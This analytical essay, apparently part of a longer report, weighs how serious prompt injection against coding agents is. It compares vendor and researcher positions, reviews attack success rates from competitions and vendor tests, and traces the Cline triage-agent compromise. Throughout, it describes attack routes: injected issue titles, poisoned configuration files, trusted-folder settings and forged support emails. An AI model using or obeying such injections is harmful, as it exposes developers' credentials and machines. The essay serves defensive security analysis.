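Vendors sometimes treat prompt injection as an ordinary permissions problem. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) covers a later set of flaws, presented in August, that an attacker could exploit through a single GitHub issue. All three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic's flaw, in which prompt injection led to code execution and stolen credentials, received a CVE. Microsoft's fix for an Outlook flaw works only if a company has turned on a particular email setting, so the CVE notice is useful even without an automatic patch.

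When a vendor declines to treat a design as a flaw, other developers may have to deal with it in each product separately. Researchers said that the way Anthropic's Model Context Protocol starts certain local programs put as many as 200,000 servers at risk, and they asked Anthropic to change it. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes Anthropic's reply that this was "an explicit part" of how such connections work, and that the design "does not represent a secure default". Anthropic did not change the protocol. By then, individual tools that used it had received ten high- or critical-severity CVEs.

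## Where the three positions part, entry by entry

Much of the argument over how serious prompt injection is comes from people answering different questions. Willison asks what a determined attacker could do to a developer who has no sandbox. Anthropic asks whether auto mode is safer than a person clicking through permission prompts, and Thacker asks which part of a product its maker should fix. All three could be right, which is hard to see when people argue only about whether the danger is "serious".

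An analyst building a threat model has to answer each of these questions separately. MATRA, by Van hamme and colleagues, has entries for threat sources, assets, attacker capability, the likelihood that remains after controls, and impact. They also choose which harmful scenarios to include and compare one set of controls with another. Shostack's outline adds a decision about who takes on the remaining risk. The table below records what each side has said publicly under seven such entries.

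| Entry | Serious and unsolved | Layered defenses make it small | Ordinary permissions problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which events count | Any attack that turns the agent's work against its user | Serious harm, whether from an attack or an accident | The specific flaw that let the harm happen; for some vendors, nothing the user consented to |
| Who attacks, and why | A skilled outsider who practices first, often to steal data | An outsider who plants text, but often nobody, because the agent makes its own mistakes | An outsider who exploits access the agent didn't need |
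| What the agent can reach | Everything the developer's account can reach, unless a sandbox prevents it | The same, minus whatever the classifier blocks | More than its job requires |
| How likely an attempt is to succeed | Likely enough, if the attacker can keep trying | Close to zero with every layer in place | Some injections will always work |
| How bad the result is | The worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools | Sometimes severe, so the classifier concentrates on irreversible actions | As bad as the access allows |
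| What to compare the risk with | The same agent in a sandbox | An average user approving commands | The same agent with only the access it needs |
| Who bears what remains | Whoever deploys the agent, though vendors should isolate it by default | Mostly the user, who should still review high-stakes changes | The developer who granted the access, or the user who trusted the project |

The last column combines the practitioners who want to reduce an agent's access with the vendors who point to the user's consent. Anthropic belongs in two columns because it defends auto mode with test results but answers some bug reports by citing the user's decision to trust a folder.

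The sides agree on more than their tone suggests. In *The Threat Model for Coding Agents is Backwards*, Pelaseyed (2026) complains that people picture a user trying to jailbreak a model, when the user of a coding agent is the victim. None of the three sides disputes that, and all agree that a large data leak would be very bad. Leaking a company's entire source code scores 10 out of 10 on Anthropic's severity scale. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

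Separating the entries also helps when two claims only seem to conflict. Willison quotes Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic as joking that the company should have titled its August announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is an agent's access to private data, strangers' text and the internet, and an agent in auto mode on a developer's machine typically still has all three. The classifier makes data theft less likely without removing any of them. Anthropic's test results can therefore support a claim about likelihood without refuting Willison's point about access.

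How good a defense looks also depends on what it is compared with. Auto mode's 89% block rate looks excellent beside the testers' 13.6%, but not to someone who wants a limit that holds every time.

### One attack under two labels

Willison (2026) corrected his description of Rehberger's August attack on Claude Code, renaming it a "confused environment attack" because the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* kept the earlier interpretation and presented the case as another example of a model following instructions in the text it reads.

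The new label changes the count of successful injections. The Next Web reports that Rehberger tried three variants five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%, or three to four successes per variant.

| What counts as a success | Successes per variant, in five runs |
| --- | --- |
| The model follows a planted instruction | 0 |
| The attacker's code runs on the developer's machine | 3 or 4 |

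The harm is the same under either definition. In most of the runs, an attacker's program ran on the machine, where it could have stolen the developer's passwords.

The firm Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's test of 720 attempts, using only scenarios with planted instructions. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible, harmful actions outside the test, so an agent that obeyed a planted instruction to do something easily reversible would apparently not have counted as a failure.

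MATRA avoids some of this difficulty because its attack trees start from harm. If analysts reclassified Rehberger's attack, they would move it to another branch of the tree, but the scenario at the top and its impact rating would stay the same.

The label matters when choosing a defense. Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help much against an attack that contains none. A sandbox limits the damage from either kind of attack, and Willison kept his advice to use one when he corrected the label.

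Commenters in a Hacker News discussion of the attack had much the same argument. One preferred to call it a trojan aimed at Claude's habits. Another thought it had nothing to do with auto mode, since it would also work in manual mode and could even fool a person working without an AI. A third answered that auto mode gives people a false sense of security, so they skip the sandbox that would have made the attack comparatively harmless. The last two disagree about whether to compare auto mode with manual mode or with a sandbox, and agreeing on a name for the attack would not resolve that.

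### What measurement could settle

What an agent can reach is the easiest entry to check, because it depends mainly on the agent's setup. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode asks the user before using its file tools outside the project folder, but a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can. In a cloud session hosted by Anthropic, the agent works in an isolated virtual machine with limited network access, and the user's GitHub credentials never enter that machine. Willison's warnings apply much more strongly to an unsandboxed local session than to such a cloud session. Judging how widely they apply would require figures on how many people use each setup.

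The likelihood of success is also measurable, but harder to measure well. When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison quotes. A strong test of that claim would let skilled outsiders revise their attacks against the current model and classifier while the agent did ordinary programming work.

If the attacks often succeeded, Anthropic would have to give up the idea that its layers bring the success rate to about zero, though it could still argue that auto mode does better than a tired reviewer. If they kept failing, Willison would have the sort of independent confirmation he asked for. The test should include his example of a package whose documentation calls for a malicious setup step. It should also include plenty of harmless setup steps, because otherwise a classifier could pass by blocking every setup step, which would make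 the agent much less useful.

Accidents need a different test. Anthropic could randomly assign similar users to auto mode or manual approval and count the serious harm in each group. More harm under auto mode would undercut the company's central comparison, while less would confirm what its study of flagged sessions could only suggest.

The permissions view depends on Thacker's estimate that injection itself is the flaw in only about 5% of cases. Researchers could test this by checking whether removing unnecessary access would have prevented each incident in a large set of confirmed reports about coding agents. If it usually would not have, because the agents needed the access that the attacks used, Thacker's argument would be much weaker for coding agents. If it usually would have, the pessimists would have less reason to treat the model's confusion as the central problem, although their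 advice to limit access would have even more support.

Real attackers are harder to count, because a successful theft may go unnoticed. One Hacker News commenter was surprised not to see more attacks like Rehberger's in the wild, and another replied that they might be happening without anyone knowing. A series of confirmed thefts from users of auto mode should worry Anthropic, but a lack of reported thefts should reassure Willison only to the extent that someone would probably have detected any that occurred.

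### What turns on definition

Thacker asks bug hunters to stop titling their reports "Prompt Injection Vulnerability" and to use titles such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". The suggested title names the harmful action but leaves out how the attacker got the agent to perform it. No experiment could show that this title is correct. It helps the programmer who has to fix the email tool, but it's less useful to a researcher who wants to know how often models follow attackers' instructions.

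Miessler objects when people call a risk something else because they have decided to accept it. In the table's terms, a company shouldn't let its answer about who bears the remaining risk determine which events it counts.

Severity also depends partly on definition. Anthropic graded the harm that agents had done in real sessions, while David C considers the worst that an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. Suppose an agent can read the password to a company's customer database, and nobody has yet tried to steal it. Anthropic would record no harm in that session, while David C would count the possible theft of every customer record. Both measures are reasonable, but a low severity rating under Anthropic's doesn't refute a high one under David C's.

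The dispute about trusting a folder is partly factual, though it looks definitional. In September 2025 Anthropic treated an unclear trust warning as a vulnerability. According to GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025), the warning had not properly explained that accepting it would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic fixed the problem by rewording the warning.

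Anthropic later rejected reports about what happens after a user agrees to trust a folder. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes Anthropic as replying that the behavior was "working as designed", because trusting a folder includes trusting the project's configuration. Anthropic gave Adversa AI much the same answer.

Whether that answer is fair depends on the newer dialog, which Adversa AI considers unclear. Anthropic's answers in 2025 and 2026 are consistent if the dialog is now clear; otherwise, the company has rejected a complaint that it once accepted. Researchers could test this by showing developers the dialog and asking what they expect to happen if they accept it.

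### What turns on who pays

The choice of comparison is largely a choice about who should do extra work. If the standard is a sandbox, someone has to set it up and deal with the tasks it breaks. A vendor can meet the standard of an average user clicking through prompts without asking anyone to do that work. People who agree on every success rate could still disagree about whether the extra safety is worth the trouble.

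Pelaseyed says each party leaves the problem to another. Companies that make coding agents assume package registries are safe, registry operators assume developers know what they are installing, and developers assume the AI knows what it is doing. Pelaseyed wants the agent companies to take responsibility, partly because many of their users now lack an engineering background. That lack of background is also a reason to doubt that a trust dialog can transfer much responsibility to the user.

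Responsibility is even harder to assign when products share a design. Adversa AI found the same behavior behind the trust dialogs of four products and concluded that a researcher can disclose a vulnerability to a vendor "but not a convention". Each vendor can say that it does what the others do, while users of all four products bear the risk.

How Anthropic divides responsibility for security with its users depends on where the agent runs. The company advises people to review suggested commands, check changes to important files, and use virtual machines to run scripts and make tool calls, especially when these interact with outside web services. Anthropic handles isolation, network limits and GitHub credentials for the Claude Code cloud sessions it hosts, while organizations that host their own are responsible for all three. So Anthropic already gives some users much of the isolation that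 Willison wants by default, and the disagreement is mostly about developers who run the agent on their own machines.

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens that auto mode's classifier uses each time the agent calls a tool. The company also makes auto mode the default for its own staff, which exposes it to some of the same risk its customers face. Neither step compensates a customer when an attack succeeds.

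Anthropic told Rehberger, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is "not a security guarantee", which leaves users responsible for much of their own protection. Crosley also attributes to Anthropic the view that isolation and network limits are the real boundary, but The Next Web presents this as Rehberger's own reading. If Anthropic did say this, it told a researcher that its default setting depends on protection many users haven't set up.

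David C leaves the remaining risk with "those owning the risk" and warns that they can't buy a product that fully removes it. The owner is usually easy to identify for a company's own application, but with a coding agent it could be the developer, the employer, the maintainers of an open-source project or the people who install its software, who have no say in how the agent runs.

Better measurements would make this argument more precise but wouldn't end it. Even if everyone agreed that one session in a million led to a stolen password, Anthropic might reasonably consider that a small loss compared with the time its users save, while a user whose password was stolen might reasonably think that someone else should have paid for a sandbox.

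### The assumptions behind the entries

Analysts also disagree because they leave out different things before they rate anything. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 written assumptions from 96 analyses of the same system, an online service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Ninety-one of the analysts were master's students and five were experts. The students worked from the same diagram for two and a half hours and listed the threats they found and the assumptions they made.

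About 59% of the assumptions excluded threats. For example, "Encryption keys are stored safely" removes every threat that starts with a stolen key. Only about 30% of the assumptions came with an explanation of their effect on the analysis. The researchers had to infer the effect of the rest from context, and in a few cases they couldn't. About 9% of the assumptions referred to an attacker, directly or indirectly, and about 12% referred to trust in outside parties.

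Some of the exclusions were probably mistakes. Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 6.5% of the students' assumptions implausible, and 23 of the 91 students made at least one of them. One was that delivery reports contained nothing useful to attackers, although the reports revealed who had received or read a document.

The short session may have encouraged students to rule threats out. The experts' assumptions excluded threats even more often, in 74% of cases, but five experts are too few to support a comparison. *A descriptive study of assumptions made in LINDDUN privacy threat elicitation* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2019), an earlier study by the same researchers, applied the method to privacy analyses of a smart metering system and got largely similar results. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (Van Landuyt, 2024) offers the student and expert data from the security study for download,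 so others can check the classifications. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) notes that analysts make risk decisions under uncertainty, which leaves room for subjective and possibly biased judgment.

Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both an assumption and its effect, so that analysts can bring back the excluded threats if the assumption fails. Anthropic's position on trusted folders meets this standard fairly well. Anthropic assumes that a user who accepts the dialog has consented to the project's whole configuration, and therefore excludes whatever the configuration then does from the threat model. Because Anthropic has stated both the assumption and its effect, Adversa AI could challenge the assumption of consent directly, and readers can see which threats return if the challenge succeeds.

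People who hold the other positions also make assumptions, and they don't always state them. Someone who plans for the worst case assumes that a capable attacker will choose this particular target. Someone who calls injection a permissions problem assumes that developers can remove the dangerous access without ruining the product. Developers can often do this for an assistant that only summarizes email, but less often for an agent that has to run the code it writes.

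### What a score can hide

Two analysts can disagree about an entry in MATRA and still get the same risk score. Suppose both assess the theft of customer data by an agent whose outgoing connections are tightly restricted. One expects injections to work and rates the likelihood of steering the agent High, while the other trusts auto mode and rates it Low. Both rate the likelihood of getting the data out as Low. MATRA takes the lower of the two likelihoods, so with a High impact both analysts get a risk of 1 × 3 = 3. The score doesn't reflect their disagreement about whether the model can resist an attack, which is much of what Willison and Anthropic are arguing about.

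Van hamme and colleagues defend their "deliberately coarse scales" partly by arguing that readers can audit the rating at each node. A reader comparing the two analysts' trees would find the same node rated High in one and Low in the other. They could then look for a test that bears on that rating and ignore the parts where the analysts agree.

This works only if the analysts publish their trees along with the totals and break the attack into comparable steps. Even then, one analyst might use "High" for a 40% chance of success and another for a 90% chance. An audit also can't settle questions that the tree leaves out. MATRA's formula has no term for the option a developer would otherwise choose, or for who bears the loss when an attack succeeds, so Willison and Anthropic could agree on every rating and still recommend different default settings.

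## How often attacks succeed in tests

Published success rates for prompt injection range from zero to above 80%, and results for Claude Opus 4.6 alone cover almost that whole range. VentureBeat took several of these results from the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that Anthropic published in February 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web page with figures from a later system card, adds results for web browsing. The email assistant that thousands of messages failed to trick also ran on Opus 4.6.

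| Where Opus 4.6 worked | Extra safeguards | What the rate counts | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained coding environment | None | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Computer operated through its screen | None | A single attempt | 17.8% |
| Computer operated through its screen | None | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Computer operated through its screen | Yes | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
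| Web browser | None | 148 cases | 80.41% |
| Web browser | Yes | 148 cases | 7.43% |
| Email assistant | Written instructions only | About 6,000 emails | 0% |

These figures can all be correct. The tests used the same model, but they differed in their tasks, attackers, safeguards and number of tries. To compare two published rates, a reader needs to know which models the testers used, who wrote the attacks and whether they could revise them, how many scenarios the testers ran, what counted as a success, and what the agent had permission to do.

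### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security firm Gray Swan hosted it, with support from AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 attempts succeeded.

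In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or email. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario combined a harmless user request, one place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker wanted. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to fix a bug while the attacker tried to make it add a backdoor. The organizers built the coding scenarios from real open-source projects and records of real coding sessions.

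The participants had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They could read the whole conversation so far, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could revise an attack after seeing the agent's response. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models, and most of the models ran without their reasoning mode. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for one-step attacks like these, and warn against using them to estimate how often attacks occur in real use.

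However, their definition of success was strict. In most scenarios the agent had to take the harmful action and then hide it from the user in its final message. If an agent sent off a password and then admitted it, the attack counted as a failure, even though the password would still have leaked.

Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time in the tool scenarios, 3.13% when the agent operated a screen, and 2.51% in coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate at 8.5%, and Kimi K2 was at 4.8%. The three Claude models had much lower rates, with 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

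The paper shows individual models' attack success rates in coding only on a bar chart, but its printed figures imply upper limits for some of them. Opus 4.5's rates were 0.6% with tools and 1.1% on screen, both above its 0.5% average, so its coding rate must have been below 0.5%. By the same reasoning, Gemini's coding rate was below 8.5%.

Even within this one competition, the answer depends heavily on what one counts:

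| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that met the full definition of success | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, hidden or not | 1–3% | About 16% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Reruns of attacks that had already beaten some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Optimists can fairly cite Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate, about one success in 200 attempts, because the attackers knew the setup and faced no filters. But a thief needs only one attack that works, so pessimists can just as fairly cite the 35%. Successes also accumulated at a roughly steady pace for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

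The low attack success rate in coding settings is encouraging, but the reason for it isn't clear. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their realistic coding sessions may have resembled the models' safety training material. Participants also chose which scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity, so some of the difference between settings may reflect where a few skilled people spent their time.

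### None in 720

The test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs used much newer models and complete products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. An attack succeeded if the agent took an irreversible, harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords, even if it hid nothing.

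Anthropic published percentages, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Product and permissions | Successful attacks | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Claude Code with permission checks bypassed | About 2 of 2,160 across three models | 0.09% |
| Codex in Auto-review mode | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex in Full Access mode | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

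With permission checks bypassed, and therefore without auto mode, the Claude models still resisted all but about two of the attacks. The test is good evidence that these models are hard to fool with these attacks, but almost no evidence of how many attacks auto mode would catch if the model were fooled. The Codex results show the effect of a permission system more clearly, since attacks succeeded about 69% less often in Auto-review mode than in Full Access mode.

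Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so every model in the test faced attacks made for a different one. This makes the comparison between models more even, but it also makes the test easier to pass than one in which attackers could practice on Opus 5 itself. In the competition, attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. For instance, none of the attacks that beat the Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5, while those that beat Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. If Opus 5 is much harder to fool than Opus 4.7, attacks optimized on the older model may have been too weak.

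In the scenarios that involved a web browser, Trajectory Labs connected both products to Chrome through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, and OpenAI's extension might have stopped some of those attacks. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published, which Anthropic says could change the results.

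### How much a zero can rule out

A product that lets through one attack in a thousand will often pass a test of 720. To find out what the zero does rule out, suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of 720 failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^720. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)^720 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%*

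Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. On these assumptions, the true success rate for one of the Claude models is probably below about 0.4%.

But Trajectory Labs didn't try 720 different attacks. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and a model that recognizes an attack once will probably recognize it the next time too. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the test contains only 72 independent results:

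*(1 − p)^72 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%*

On this reading, as many as 4% of scenarios like these could contain an attack that works. This bound is ten times as high because it assumes that repeating a scenario adds no information. Using three Claude models also adds little information, since all three were tested on the same 72 scenarios.

I think the 4% bound is safer to use because results clustered in other tests. In the competition, attacks that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time on the same model. If each attempt had independently had the model's overall chance of success, the Claude reruns would have worked only about 1% of the time.

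Older figures for Opus 4.5 show the same clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached about 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. Repetition helps the attacker a great deal, but less than it would if attempts were independent, because some scenarios stay hard however often someone tries.

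Neither bound covers attacks unlike the ones in the test. The calculation treats the 72 scenarios as a random sample of the attacks that matter, but nobody can draw such a sample because attackers haven't invented all of them yet. A new kind of attack could succeed at any rate, however often the old ones failed.

### Fixed sets and targeted attacks

Rehberger's attack, which was aimed specifically at auto mode, succeeded 60–80% of the time in very small samples. *Prompt Injection Hijacks Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Security Arsenal, argues that this result "directly contradicts" the zero success rate in the test Anthropic commissioned.

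A product that stops all 720 attempts in a fixed set can still be open to a targeted attack, even leaving aside the dispute over whether the targeted attack was a prompt injection. The fixed set measures how the product does on average against attacks that someone chose in advance, so it can miss a weakness. A targeted attempt tests whether a skilled person can find at least one attack that works.

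The 60–80% success rate also applies only to one attack, not to attacks on auto mode in general. Rehberger had presumably kept the attack that worked and dropped the ones that didn't. The figure is rough even for that attack, because four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

Fixed sets are still useful because a company can run the same set on two versions of a model and see whether the newer one has improved. This is hard to do with human attackers, who learn between rounds. UK AISI's *CodeIPI* is a small fixed set for coding agents. It has 35 samples with planted instructions and 10 harmless samples, which help testers catch an agent that treats everything as an attack. The agent gets a command shell and Python inside a container with no network connection. Decoy secrets in the container help show whether the agent has misbehaved,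 and the scoring records whether an agent that resisted also warned the user.

With only 35 injected samples, though, even a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. A published test set also becomes less useful as companies train against similar attacks. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Gray Swan replaced an older benchmark with its current one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on the older one.

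The most useful measure of a targeted attack would be how much work it took. If an expert needs a month to find an attack that works, fewer people will attempt it than if it takes an afternoon. Published reports often give the success rate of the finished attack but leave out the failed ideas that came before it. The competition comes closer to measuring effort because it counted every attempt, including those participants never submitted for judging. Counting only the submitted attacks would have raised the overall success rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

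### Six thousand emails

Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that about 6,000 attempts to extract the OpenClaw assistant's secret had failed in Fernando Irarrázaval's email challenge. The challenge was neither a fixed set of attacks nor a sustained attack by experts.

Irarrázaval's account from the third day, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), describes 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. Some senders pretended to be an administrator, an auditor or the assistant's future self, and several tried languages other than English. The assistant's only defense was about fifteen lines of instructions. Irarrázaval thought the fake support tickets and other messages posing as legitimate requests came closest to working.

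The 6,000 emails were far from independent attempts, since they all went to one assistant with one secret and one set of instructions. If they had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant also began to skip emails on the grounds that they looked like more prompt injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a "coordinated security exercise". A normal inbox contains mostly honest mail, so an assistant there would have less reason to be suspicious.

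The senders also had little feedback to learn from. Most made only one attempt, and the assistant did not reply to everyone because of the cost of running the model, which Irarrázaval regretted. An attacker would have learned something from each reply about what to try next, and Irarrázaval considered one patient person with twenty exchanges more dangerous than someone who sends twenty variations at once.

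*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes an earlier email challenge in which participants could revise their messages as they tried to make a simulated assistant use its tools without authorization. The organizers varied both the model and the defenses. Irarrázaval tested only one model, which was Anthropic's most capable at the time, and thinks the choice of model is probably why nobody succeeded.

His result is good evidence that casual attackers can't easily get a strong model to reveal a secret it was instructed to protect. But the same model, Opus 4.6, failed in about 80% of unprotected browser cases, where attackers had prepared more carefully and the agent had to act on the pages it read.

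### Where "above 85%" comes from

At the other extreme, Maloyan and Namiot state in a January 2026 survey that success rates "exceed 85%" when attackers adapt to the defense. They ran no attacks themselves, so the figure comes from earlier work, mainly two 2025 studies that measured different things.

MCPSecBench, a benchmark for the Model Context Protocol, covers 17 types of attack. More than 85% of them compromised at least one of the platforms tested. That figure counts attack types, so it doesn't measure how likely any particular attempt is to work. If 15 of the 17 types each succeeded on one weak platform and failed everywhere else, the result would still be 88%.

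The other is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which did measure how often adaptive attacks got past defenses. Maloyan and Namiot list its results for six systems, most of them filters that try to detect injected text:

| Defense | Success rate originally reported | Success rate with adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI | Under 5% | 93% |
| PromptGuard | Under 3% | 91% |
| PIGuard | Under 5% | 89% |
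| TaskTracker | Under 8% | 85% |
| Instruction detection | Under 12% | 82% |
| Model Armor | Under 10% | 78% |

These six average about 86%, but only three of them are above 85%. Elsewhere in the survey, Maloyan and Namiot say the same research shows rates above 78% in one place and above 90% in another. They also give different figures for what the survey covers, with 42 attack techniques and 18 defenses in the summary but 31 and 12 in the introduction.

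The table still gives a strong reason not to take a low attack success rate on a fixed test set at face value. Defenses that seemed to stop at least 88% of attacks failed to stop most of them once the attackers could adapt. But the table doesn't show that 85% of attacks on Claude Code or Codex succeed today, because the attackers were optimizing against particular filters from 2025 and neither product relies on a filter alone.

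AIShellJack, another 2025 study in the survey, is closer to coding agents. It tested 314 attack texts planted in the configuration files that coding tools read when a developer opens a project. Success rates ranged from 41%, for attacks meant to gain lasting access, to 84%, for those meant to steal data. AI Productivity, a website that reviews such tools, reports similar rates for attacks on Cursor: 83.4% with automatic model selection, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.1% with Claude 4.

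These rates are high partly because the tools treated the files as trusted instructions from the project's owner. Tools place less trust in bug reports and web pages, so attacks there are harder. The models tested are also several generations old, so the figures are better evidence of how dangerous that design was in 2025 than of how current products perform.

### Models from the second half of 2026

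More recent models do much better on comparable tests. Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks that had already worked in public competitions, and the companies report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. According to TechFeed, the version in Anthropic's July report on Opus 5 had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, used a larger set that included attacks from April.

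| Attack set | Earlier model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

Each row shows a large improvement within one company. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the OpenAI models faced additional and more recent attacks.

OpenAI also tests its models with an automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of the attacker's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the previous model, against which 3.77% succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same 3.77% as the top of the range for GPT-5.6. So the published attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol is about 4%, 6%, 19% or 27%, depending on the test and the permissions. OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker,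 so its own test may be easier for them than one with unfamiliar attacks.

Claude's results have changed most in browser tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. Even so, the change from Opus 4.6's results a few months earlier is far too large to be chance.

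Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tests had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the February coding test, the success rate against the older Opus 4.6 was 0%. Anthropic probably made the attacks stronger in between, since its newer model is unlikely to have become easier to fool. Rates from different system cards therefore can't safely be compared, even when the company and the type of task are the same.

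Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 calls the model the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark. Anthropic counts an attack there as successful if the model follows an injected instruction, whereas the Trajectory Labs test counts irreversible harm. Some of the answers come from Opus 4.8, which may respond when one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1. Anthropic included these answers in the test because users will receive them too.

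Other companies have published less than Anthropic. In a comparison of safety reports from around mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested injection in four kinds of environment and OpenAI in one, while Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta had results from one benchmark of 97 tasks. OpenAI's test used known attacks on connected services, and the company has since dropped it because recent models do too well for the results to be informative.

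## How often attacks have happened in practice

Estimates of how often attackers hijack coding agents tend to mix four kinds of case. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers make an attack work on their own machines, as Rehberger did with auto mode. A disclosed flaw is a weakness in a real product, like those in Comment and Control, but attackers may never have exploited it. Malicious text in the wild shows that somebody tried an attack, even if no agent read the text. A real victim has lost something, such as a password, money or control of a machine. Researchers have published dozens of demonstrations and flaws and have found thousands of planted texts, but they have confirmed very few victims.

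### The unauthorized Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding tool with more than five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers turned on a triage agent that could run commands and that shared a storage area with the release system. Anyone with a free GitHub account could start the agent by filing a bug report.

In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) tested an injection on a copy of the Cline project, and it worked every time. Only 0.5% of attempts against the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in Gray Swan's competition. The setup probably explains much of the difference. Cline's software inserted the title of each report directly into the agent's instructions, so a stranger's words looked like part of the maintainers' request. The injection was also a request to install a package, which developers do all the time.

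| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 1 | Khan reports the flaw privately to Cline |
| January 28 | An unknown account files a bug report with an injection in its title |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan they have working Cline credentials |
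| February 11 | Cline says it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| February 17 | Someone publishes an unauthorized release |

Khan sent follow-up messages in January and February, including one to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. Cline removed the agent within half an hour after he went public. It then tried to replace its credentials, but according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it deleted the wrong one for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The page Cline used to check showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked.

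The unauthorized release was a copy of Cline's command-line program with one added step, which installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. It was available for about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems also download packages. Cline says its extensions for the VS Code and JetBrains editors were never affected.

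### Whether the intruder used the injection

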